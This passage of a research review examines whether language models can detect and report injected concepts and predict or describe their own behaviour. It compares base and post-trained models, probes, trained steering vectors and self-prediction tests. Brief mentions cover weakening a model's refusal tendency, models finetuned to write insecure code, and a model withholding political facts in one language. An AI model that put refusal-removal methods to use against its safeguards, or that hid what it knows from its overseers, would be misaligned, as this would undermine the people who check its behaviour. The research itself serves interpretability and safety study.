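Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation. They instead studied attention heads directly, using their test in which the model must say which of ten words, if any, received an injection. In each of three tuned models, they found 32 "gate heads" that affect whether the model names a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help determine which position it names. When they took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named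 the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5%. Resetting the gate heads made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered, perhaps because their task does not require the model to say where the injection was. But both studies found a separate stage that controls whether the model reports what earlier layers have detected. Zou and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show when in training that stage develops.

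### What the base model already has

Macar and colleagues compared three gates in the base and tuned versions of Gemma. In the tuned model, each gate was most active when nothing was injected and less active with injections in either direction. This pattern was much weaker or absent in the base model. They conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism. When they repeated the layer-by-layer replacements in the base model, no part had a meaningful effect.

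The comparison of gates is suggestive, but the transcoders were trained on the tuned model. If the base model has a similar gate that points in a slightly different direction, these transcoders would show it only faintly. The layer-by-layer result adds little because the base model outputs "yes" about as often with an injection as without one, so there is no difference to attribute to any single layer.

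Macar and colleagues compared the gates in the two models, but not the carriers. Nobody has yet shown that the same carriers exist in the base model, or that they could suppress a gate if it had one. Even if the gates are new, the carriers may be inherited. They look like features that text prediction would produce, since a model needs to represent geology and exclamations to predict text about rocks or excited people.

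The closest measurement comes from a different model and task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through pretraining. The model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a vector to its activations on one of them, and then had to say which one. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the position where the model answers.

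After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The information was available long before the model could report it, and the model learned to report it without any post-training. In a companion result cited by Rubin and colleagues, Fornasiere and colleagues also found that Olmo models learn during pretraining to locate random noise in their activations.

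This is strong evidence against the view that only assistant training can produce reports about altered activations, but weaker evidence that pretraining teaches a model to monitor itself. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights, because any large disturbance changes what attention passes on to later positions. The model's own accuracy also fell from 89.6% when the injection was at the first layer to 37.7% when an injection of the same strength was six layers later. At the first layer, a disturbance four times the size of a typical activation may be much like garbling the words, and detecting garbled text helps a model predict what comes next. The released base model had also been through midtraining, which included instruction data.

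The question also stated that an alteration might have occurred. The scoring allowed only the nine sentence numbers as answers, so the model never had to decide whether to say "none", the decision that the gates control in Gemma. Macar and colleagues found that an Olmo base model's yes-or-no answers did not distinguish injections from control trials. Together, these results suggest that a base model can use the trace of a disturbance to choose between options, but lacks a reliable default answer of "no" that the trace could change. However, the two studies injected at different layers, which may partly explain the contrast.

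### Removing the restraints on a tuned model

Post-training seems to make detection reports more reliable but also to suppress some of them. Weakening the tuned Gemma's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with some false alarms, and raised the share of injections that the model both detected and named from 4.6% to 24.1%. Macar and colleagues also saw improvements in four other models, although the gain in Olmo was small and appeared only at some settings.

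A separate training experiment suggests that models don't report these signals because they have learned to deny having internal states. Macar and colleagues trained five tuned models to prefer replies that affirm having internal states, or something that plays the same role, over replies that deny it. Detection generally rose, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional sharply raised false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect. The content of the denials therefore seems to matter more than tone.

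Refusal and the gates appear to be separate restraints, because the gates respond to injections in much the same way after the refusal tendency is weakened. This makes it harder to argue that refusal training merely hides a detector inherited from the base model. If refusal training were the only obstacle, the base model, which has had none, should detect injections better than its assistant does.

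Macar and colleagues got an even larger gain by training only a single vector, which they added to the feed-forward output at layer 29 on every trial. They trained it on 8,000 examples based on 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false alarms.

A constant push toward "yes" can reveal a difference that already exists, which could explain the lack of false alarms even though the vector contains a direction that promotes "yes". Suppose the score for "yes" is 10 points behind "no" without an injection and 5 points behind with one. The model will say "yes" in less than 1% of trials in either case. Adding 6 points to "yes" on every trial raises the rates to 1.8% without an injection and 73% with one. The push contains no information about the injection, so the difference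 must come from the model.

The vector made the model worse at two other kinds of self-monitoring. The model detected 16.1% of prefilled replies with the vector and 36.3% without it. On one set of exam questions, when a hint had changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint 21.5% of the time with the vector and 37.5% without it. Its replies were also about half as long with the vector. The vector seems to make the model more assertive, which helps when it would otherwise wrongly answer "no" by default and hurts when it should doubt its own text.

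### Training models to report injections

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, used LoRA to finetune seven instruction-tuned models directly to report injected concepts. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Training raised the share of injections that Qwen 2.5 32B detected from 7.9% to 95.5%. The trained model named the concept in 71.2% of trials and had no false positives. Detection was lower in other models, reaching only 50.0% in DeepSeek 7B and 43.3% in Llama 3 8B.

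Rivera and Africa argue that finetuning redirects an existing computation. In Gemma 2 9B, they used a simple linear formula to predict fairly accurately how an injection two-thirds of the way through the network would change the final layer's activations. The formula worked almost as well before finetuning as after. But the change it predicted for the original model did not trigger a detection report in the finetuned one. They infer that the network already carried injected vectors forward predictably, and that finetuning turned them towards a direction linked to "yes".

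The original model in this comparison was already an assistant, so the computation could have come from either pretraining or post-training. Although the training was small, it cut Gemma's score on maths word problems from 82.8% to 13.0% and its MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%. Training that did this much damage could also have built something new. When the researchers scaled the added weights to 70% of full strength, the maths score recovered to 66.5% and detection was still 77%, so the damage is not essential to the ability.

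The models learned something fairly specific. The finetuned Gemma detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but missed at least 90% of the vectors from other extraction methods that pointed in very different directions. The training data may have encouraged this by including random vectors as examples to reject. *Can LLMs Introspect?* warns that finetuning may install a mechanism for one task without revealing a general capacity, and a general sense that something is wrong would not easily explain these results.

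Smaller models' activations can clearly show an intervention even when their answers give no information about it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether their computation had changed. Their answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. In the two models where he had calibrated the intervention's strength, probes told the runs apart with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model finetuned to report such changes was almost always right.

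One of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. But it stated lower confidence in that answer after an intervention, so its confidence carried some of the signal that its answer did not (AUROC 0.647). *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for an injected pain state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it without error, but without that training its reports of the state hardly exceeded those in control conditions.

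### A signal that fades before the output

*Latent Introspection* shows where a detection signal can be lost. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed the first message and a fixed reply, then stopped before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only from what it had stored about those earlier positions. The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes".

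With the standard question, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model's replies gave almost no sign that it had detected anything. But when the researchers converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, they saw a large difference between the two conditions from about layer 48 onwards. The difference peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and shrank sharply in the last two or three of the network's 64 layers.

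Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, and it fell again in the late layers.

A raised "yes" in the middle layers could be a side effect of the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports that in a small model, injection raised "yes" no more on the detection question than on factual questions whose answer is "no". Lederman and Mahowald, however, found that injection lowered the "yes" ratio on such factual questions. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model, injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions but raised "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions about common misconceptions. Part of the signal could therefore come from greater uncertainty.

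The prompt strongly affected how much of the signal reached the output. This model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier internal states. Filler text of the same length and an upbeat text about gardening helped much less with the same question.

The document did not help every model. The table averages how often a model correctly answers "yes" after an injection and how often it correctly answers "no" without one, so guessing scores 50%.

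| Average accuracy (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did well without the document. With it, the model claimed to detect an injection in 97% of trials that had none. Its average accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said "yes" in only about 73% of trials with a real injection, so it was less likely to say "yes" when there was an injection than when there wasn't. The document seems mainly to make models more likely to say "yes". That helps a model that has a signal but firmly answers "no", and makes the answers much less accurate for a model that was already using its signal.

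The document's accuracy does not explain its effect either. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler. The model could answer this question from the concept's lingering influence without detecting an injection, so these higher scores are not directly comparable with those on the more specific question. They do show that one failed prompt is weak evidence of what a model contains.

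### The missing test on base models

Adding a document to a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a single fixed vector can add very little computation. When either produces accurate reports, the tuned model must already have had most of what it needed to make them. This is good evidence that the interventions elicit an ability the tuned model already had, but it doesn't show that the base model had it too. Preference training could have built the path from the carriers to the gates, and refusal training could then have partly blocked it, in which case the same interventions would still uncover the ability.

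Repeating the interventions on base checkpoints would settle this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recommend comparing base and tuned models under their protocol. If a base model showed the same rise in "yes" in its middle layers after an injection into earlier text, the signal would predate post-training, whatever the model then answered. A transcoder trained on the base model could then show whether it has the carriers and anything resembling a gate.

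Researchers could test the pathway from signal to report by training a separate vector for each of Olmo's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints, with the same concepts and number of examples, and comparing the gains on new concepts. A large gain in the base model with few false alarms would be the best support yet for the strict elicitation hypothesis. If probes could find the injection at every stage but the vector worked only from DPO onwards, preference training would have added the connection between signal and report.

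Such a study would need a checkpoint from before midtraining and should also include a very early one, such as the checkpoint at 8.4 billion tokens, where the location of a disturbance was easy to decode but the model could not report it. If the vector produced accurate reports even there, the skill would probably come from training the vector, and success on the finished base model would be weak evidence of what it had learned in pretraining.

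## Predicting and describing its own behaviour

Users are more likely to ask an assistant what it would do in some situation, or why it made a choice, than to ask about a concept that researchers injected. Researchers can check the answers by running the model, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model used information about itself, because an outside observer who has read enough of the assistant's replies can also predict many of them. The model has privileged access only if it predicts its own behaviour better than an observer with the same evidence.

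After extra training, some assistants can predict or describe their own behaviour when the questions are simple and concern short replies. In other experiments the advantage disappears. Few of the studies include base models, so they are better evidence of what assistants can learn than of where the ability comes from.

### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

In the standard test, researchers record how one model, A, responds to many prompts. They train A to answer questions about its own responses, and train another model, B, to answer the same questions about A from the same records. Both models then predict how A would respond to new prompts:

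margin = A's accuracy in predicting A − B's accuracy in predicting A

A positive margin suggests that A is using something the records do not contain.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on assistants from OpenAI and Meta. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked for the second character of the reply it would write, without letting it write the reply. After both models were trained on the same records of Llama 3 70B's behaviour, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the models predicted GPT-4o instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the margins of 16.7 and 12.8 points do not simply reflect one model being the better predictor.

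Before this training, the models predicted their own behaviour hardly better than a simple baseline, so ordinary post-training had not given them a usable skill at the task. After the training, their predictions were calibrated, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more finetuning, its predictions changed too. A model that had only memorised a description of its old behaviour should have kept repeating that description, unless the new finetuning also rewrote it.

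Binder and colleagues found the advantage on simple tasks but could not produce it on more complex ones, and the training did not carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge. They also acknowledge that a model could pass by self-simulation, computing the reply it would give and then extracting the second character. This uses information that another model lacks, but it would not explain why the model gives that reply.

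*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) looked for the same advantage in more varied behaviour. An AI investigator found surprising replies to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and sampled new replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Models then had to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour.

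The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples of each model's behaviour. On new cases, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples. Both at best approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the conversation but had not been trained on the task.

The training still made self-prediction much more accurate. In one test, a user stated an opinion about a moral dispute, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Qwen3-8B always answered "yes" before training, but afterwards it did so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of the cases where it had not. An assistant can evidently get much better at describing its behaviour by learning about it as an outsider would.

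Earlier results on hints in prompts conflict. Li and colleagues found privileged access with the same Qwen and Llama models, while Binder and colleagues found none with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may need to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before any private signal can improve its predictions, and learning that pattern would take more data when the behaviour is varied.

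### Comparing a model with its near-copies

Even when a model predicts its own behaviour clearly better than another model does, the gap may reflect differences between the two models. If each model uses its own answer as its prediction for every model, it will predict itself best without representing anything about itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore argue, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, that a model should be compared with one that is almost identical to it.

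They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training them to predict themselves. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The researchers measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities of the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

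They also asked the model which sentence was better, or which it was more likely to produce, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a near-copy's. Some OLMo 2 models could serve as near-copies because they differ only in the order of their training data.

On the 294 pairs that divided the models, answers and direct preferences were weakly correlated, never above 0.25 even within one model. The correlation was higher between models with similar preferences, but it was no higher within a single model than that similarity would predict. The researchers found the same pattern when models chose between two next words. That experiment included random word sequences with no correct continuation, where shared knowledge of English could not hide any advantage a model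 had in reporting its own preferences. The models judged grammar well by both methods, so a failure to understand the questions does not explain the result.

This is compatible with the findings of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. It is stronger evidence that privileged access does not arise spontaneously than that training cannot produce it.

*Me, Myself, and π* reports a positive result without training. In its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, models have to predict a word up to ten places into their own reply, or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma if they reasoned step by step. They also have to identify which of five versions of a question produced one of their replies, and write clues to help a fresh copy of the model guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p =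 0.021).

However, the other models had not studied the target's behaviour, so they had less evidence than in the standard test. The clue task is also easy to pass without self-knowledge, because two copies of a model share the same associations. Nearly every model scored above 90% on it.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to predict its choice in an ethical dilemma without reasoning first, its prediction was closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer was. They conclude that it has some access to its long-term behaviour. In Qwen3-32B, whose activations they could inspect, asking for a prediction made attention spread more evenly across the prompt. Copying that attention pattern into a run where the model answered directly reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its leaning. The researchers suggest that the wider attention allows a more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction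 may have improved the model's thinking about the dilemma without drawing on any knowledge of itself.

### Describing tendencies learned in training

Models can also describe tendencies they learned in training, even when neither the finetuning examples nor the later prompts state those tendencies. Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples of risk-seeking choices, and the models then reported being risk-seeking. Models finetuned to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure.

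Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could describe a learned tendency in numerical detail. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Five attributes described each option, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

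score = Σ weight × value of the attribute

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 20, and is choosing between two flats that match on every other attribute. A flat with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for light scores −38, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores −10, so he takes the dim flat with low ceilings.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights. They used the models' new choices to infer the weights the models had learned, which correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

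| Correlation between reported and actual weights (Plunkett and colleagues) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant's reports, compared with the finetuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After finetuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no finetuned preferences, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
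| New characters with no finetuned preferences, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Common sense cannot explain this accuracy, because the original assistants' correlations were near zero. The models also could not have inferred the weights by reading their own choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

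The models may instead have recalled a fact learned in training. Finetuning on Macbeth's choices could teach a model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, much as reading a description of him would. The model could then report this fact without observing how it makes the decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that finetuning may have made accurate reports more likely as a side effect, and that they did not test whether the models introspect. Their use of characters makes recall more plausible, since any model trained on the same choices could presumably learn the same facts about Macbeth.

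Song, Mahowald and Hu raise a similar objection to Betley and colleagues' results. Pretraining text may already associate insecure code with descriptions of dangerous code, so training a model to write insecure code could also make it more likely to produce those descriptions. The model's report would then share a cause with its behaviour without depending on it.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by steering the model so that its choices change temporarily while its weights stay the same. If the model still reported the preference from its training, it would probably be recalling a fact. Further finetuning is less useful here because it can change both the behaviour and the stored description of it. For the same reason, the updated self-predictions in *Looking Inward* do not prove that the model was observing its new behaviour.

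Report training improved the models' reports about characters with no finetuned preferences, so it taught them more than the answers for particular characters. But a model uses common sense both to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would buy and to describe what matters to him. Plunkett and colleagues did not give a second model the same evidence, so the gains could come from information that an outsider could also use.

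### Conditions for genuine introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel say introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Their formal version of privileged access requires the correct answer to share a lot of information with the model's activations but little with the prompt text.

This version needs some qualification, because in an unaltered model the text determines the activations, so anyone who can run a copy of the model could in principle recover the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by requiring introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. It gives the example of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer and correctly concludes that she has a fever. Although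 the reading depends on her body, she isn't introspecting, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

They asked four GPT and Gemini assistants to write a sentence and judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. When the researchers compared low and high settings, the models' judgements of themselves were no better than chance, and no better than their judgements of other models.

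Temperature is a demanding test because it changes the probabilities after the network has computed them, so the network could detect it only through the sampled words. But a high temperature produces more surprising words, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found activations that track surprise. The models in the temperature experiment may therefore have had a useful signal but based their answers on style instead of using it.

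Second-order computation is harder to establish. When a model labels a film review as positive, its answer comes from its activations, but nobody would call this introspection. Evidence for a second-order process could include separate circuits and separate kinds of failure, such as a correct answer with misjudged confidence. Behaviour alone cannot supply this evidence. A model that simulates itself, for example, could have privileged access to its next reply while using little more than the computation that ordinarily produces it.

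They also re-examined two tests that had seemed to show models monitoring their activations. In "biofeedback" experiments, Ji-An and colleagues used a probe to score a model's activations as the model read sentences about moral and immoral acts. They turned the scores into labels, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but it could have succeeded by noticing that one label went with immoral acts.

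To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The accuracy of two Llama 3.1 assistants fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label. In another version, they derived the labels from the main patterns of variation in the activations, without using any moral labels. A classifier given only the input words' initial representations, before the network had processed them, generally did as well as the model.

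The second test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned. A prompt might present Rome as the capital of France, and the model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured the answer it had learned. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time and Llama 3 70B 46%. A classifier that saw only the initial representations of two names, here "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time for Gemma and 50% for Llama. Well-known facts may be harder for a prompt to override, so the names alone can help with the prediction.

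These controls remove much of the evidence that models were reading their own activations. But the shuffled labels are a hard test, because they define an arbitrary pattern that the model may never have had a reason to report. A model could fail to report that pattern and still have access to states that affect its decisions, just as people can report a feeling but not the activity of an arbitrary group of neurons.

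### Evidence from base models

Binder, Plunkett, Karvonen and their colleagues all gave extra training to models that were already post-trained assistants, and the Introspect-Bench evaluation also used post-trained assistants. When the extra training worked, it may have connected mechanisms from pretraining, used mechanisms from assistant training or built new ones. Self-simulation could plausibly come from pretraining, since a base model already computes likely continuations and can answer simple questions about text. But the experiments did not test whether a base model can combine these two abilities.

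Song, Mahowald and Hu tested OLMo 2 only in base form, and several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in both base and tuned forms. They treated the two forms of a model as one kind of similar pair. After they controlled for how similar the models' preferences were, a model's answers matched its counterpart's preferences about as closely as its own. The differences in correlation were at most about 0.03, and none was statistically significant. Tuning therefore gave the tuned version no visible access to its own probabilities, but the analysis pools both directions of comparison and does not show whether base or tuned models answer more accurately.

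A base model and its assistant would also be a useful pair for the standard test. Researchers could train both to predict the base model's replies, then train fresh copies of both to predict the assistant's. If each model predicted its own replies better than the other model did, privileged access would not depend on assistant training. If only the assistant had this advantage, post-training would probably have contributed something, although the base model's replies would also be harder to predict because they are more varied. Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of single answers would reduce that problem.

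Jędrzej Maczan found that base models produced more than 90 times as much self-referential behaviour as the control baselines, and that instruction tuning increased it by a factor of 2.4. Probes on middle-layer activations could distinguish base from tuned models with 89 to 99% accuracy. Maczan concludes that self-reference emerges in pretraining and that tuning amplifies and reshapes it.

This supports the elicitation hypothesis for self-reference, but not for self-knowledge. A base model can imitate the self-descriptions in its pretraining text even if none of them are true of it. The probes show that tuning changes the activations, but not that either model can identify which version it is. If self-descriptions reflected self-knowledge, models that behave differently would describe themselves differently, and each model's description would fit its own behaviour better than it fit the other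 model's behaviour.

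## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. "No measurement" marks questions that none of the studies described so far tested.

| Ability | Signal in the base model | Can the base model express it? | Stage that changes this | Training needed | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated answer probabilities | Yes | Yes, when it answers directly | SFT or DPO, usually for the worse | None | Not acquisition, since post-training often damages the ability |
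| Stated confidence and predicted success | Probably, for how consistent its answers are | Partly: it can rate its answers true or false | No measurement by stage | 20 worked examples for true-or-false ratings; about 2,000 questions for useful percentages in a small assistant | Elicitation for the signal; open for the report |
| Declining questions about unfamiliar names | Yes | No: one base model was more cautious about real names | Chat training as a whole; no measurement by stage | No measurement | Elicitation for the signal, acquisition for the pathway |
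| Recognising its own text | None found, though it reacts to surprising text | No | SFT, then DPO and RL, for confidence on its own text; no measurement by stage for claims of authorship | No measurement in base models | Acquisition, unless a base model has no single author to recognise |
| Saying whether a concept was injected | No measurement | No | DPO | 5,000 preference pairs in Olmo; more in Gemma | Undecided |
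| Internal traces of an injection | Yes, for its location; no measurement for the evidence carriers | Yes, for its location, at some layers | Pretraining for location; post-training for the gates | One trained vector in an assistant; no measurement in base models | Elicitation for location, acquisition for the gates |
| Predicting its own behaviour | No measurement | No sign of privileged access without extra training | No measurement by stage | No measurement in base models | Undecided |

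### Early signals and later reports

Base models do best on signals about what they know, such as calibrated answer probabilities and the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. Reliable reports mostly appear after chat training, preference training or special training in stating confidence. A model's ability to recognize its own text also comes later, and the base model seems to lack even the signal for it.

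Much of this pattern comes from comparing different model families, which could be misleading. The Olmo 3 family provides a partial check because researchers tested three of the abilities on its 32-billion-parameter models. The model learned to locate a disturbance in its activations during pretraining, became more confident on its own text after SFT, and began to distinguish injections from control trials after DPO. Self-monitoring apparently does not emerge at a single point in training.

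The same training method can also help one ability and harm another. In Mistral 7B, the DPO version was less well calibrated than the version with only SFT. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the model first reported injections more often than it raised false alarms after the DPO stage. DPO could cause both results by making a model's answers firmer. This would push probabilities towards extremes that accuracy does not justify, but a firm default of "no" would also remove the false alarms that make a base model's reports useless. Nobody has measured calibration and injection detection in the same checkpoints, so this remains a guess.

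A larger comparison also suggests that post-training does not shift all aspects of a model's self-description together. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) scored 67 pairs of base and post-trained models on two measures of how they describe themselves. One measure rose with post-training in 62 pairs. The shifts in the two measures were uncorrelated (−0.03) after adjusting for changes in the models' general tendency to agree. The scores measure what models say about themselves, not whether it is true, so they are evidence about self-reports more than about self-monitoring.

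### Connecting existing signals to reports

A natural compromise between the two hypotheses is that pretraining supplies the signals and post-training connects them to reports. The case of unfamiliar names fits this view well. The base version of Gemma 2 already distinguishes known names from unknown ones, and chat training reverses the base model's tendency to be more cautious about the known ones.

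Political censorship offers a parallel to the self-monitoring cases. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) separates a model's recognition of a topic from "routing", the learned step that determines how it responds. Frank trained probes on nine open-weight models to identify prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The probes were 100% accurate on their training prompts, but this was weak evidence that the models recognized the subjects. In Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels also scored 100%, because 48 prompts are too few to constrain a classifier with thousands of inputs. Frank therefore trained probes on five subjects and tested them on a sixth. Average accuracy on the sixth was still 94 to 100% at the best layer of each of the eight models tested this way.

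The models differed far more in their answers than in their recognition of the subjects. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B used propaganda framing in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B used it in none and answered accurately 88% of the time. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 questions in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong. It evidently had the knowledge it withheld in Chinese.

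Frank's interventions give less support to this account. He concludes that removing the direction for political sensitivity restores factual answers in three of four models. But in the human-rated sample, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention caused 39% of answers to describe the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

Frank did not compare any base model with its own assistant either. Developers use different pretraining data as well as different post-training, so some differences between the models' answers could come from pretraining. His clearest example of recognition without censorship is Yi-1.5-9B, which never refused a political question in English, but he left that model out of his main results because of problems with its data. The study supports a distinction between recognising something and acting on it, but doesn't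 show which training stage links the two.

The compromise view, that post-training connects signals already in the model to its output, fails in several cases of self-monitoring. Calibration needs no new connection, because a base model's answer probabilities already express its uncertainty. For stated confidence, ordinary post-training often fails to connect that uncertainty to what the model says.

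Reports can also develop without post-training, as they did in the base model that Rubin and colleagues tested. Their second experiment shows that the existence of a signal can mean little. They disturbed one of nine sentences in networks with random weights, without asking a question or mentioning that anything might change. At a high injection strength, a probe identified the sentence from a later, undisturbed position 31.5% of the time, and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Without a disturbance, it did so 11.5% and 10.9% of the time, close to chance. Some traces of a disturbance therefore come from the structure of the network and require neither pretraining nor post-training.

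Own-text recognition presents the opposite problem. If post-training created the consistent style that the model recognises, the base model had nothing equivalent to connect.

Even where a signal exists, the model may need more than one simple step to turn it into an answer. Macar and colleagues tested this in the tuned Gemma 3 27B by injecting the difference between two concepts, such as bread minus justice, and then the reverse. If detection depended on a single direction that pushes the answer towards "yes", at most one of the two injections could trigger a report. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detects, both injections triggered reports in 23.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% among pairs that it usually misses. The model must therefore respond to some departures from normal in either direction, which requires further computation between the signal and the answer. The gates,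 which post-training seems to develop, perform such computation.

### What counts as unlocking

Whether post-training "unlocks" an ability depends partly on how much training still counts as unlocking. A similar problem affects the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Supporters point out that finetuning on about 1,000 examples, changing a small share of the weights, or writing a good prompt can turn a base model into a capable assistant. Critics reply that more training can often raise performance well above what a small amount of finetuning achieves.

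Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put these arguments on one scale. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

complexity of task T at score δ, given weights θ = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and its length is the number of bits needed to store all of this. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that otherwise require a long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so any working program gives only an upper limit on it.

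For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised accuracy on school maths problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. No program tested raised the 7-billion-parameter model above 1.1% when its weights were random. After pretraining, a program of about 5 million bits raised its score to 67.6%. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. On this measure, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. However, the post-training data included training material for the same maths test, which may explain part of that reduction.

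The measure needs a restriction when applied to injection detection. A program with free access to the weights could detect every injection by running the same text again without the injection and comparing the activations, even though the model had monitored nothing. To test self-monitoring, the program may change the prompt or the weights, but the model itself must produce the answer.

The single vector that Macar and colleagues trained for the tuned Gemma 3 27B meets this condition. Gemma's activations have 5,376 numbers at each position, so storing the vector at 16 bits per number takes about 86,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. That is a short program for a gain of 75 percentage points in detection, by the standards of the maths results.

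Researchers have not tried such a vector on the base model. The closest evidence comes from DPO on the base version of Olmo, which produced a detection rate 8.4 points above the false alarm rate. Suppose each of the 5,000 preference pairs contains 1,000 tokens and the model can compress the text to one bit per token. The preference data, counted as a program, would then be about 5 million bits long, nearly 60 times the length of the vector, and would achieve much less. The comparison is rough because the models differ and DPO did not train the model on the task. But no published program is known to bring a base model near the 38-point difference that the tuned Gemma shows without any help.

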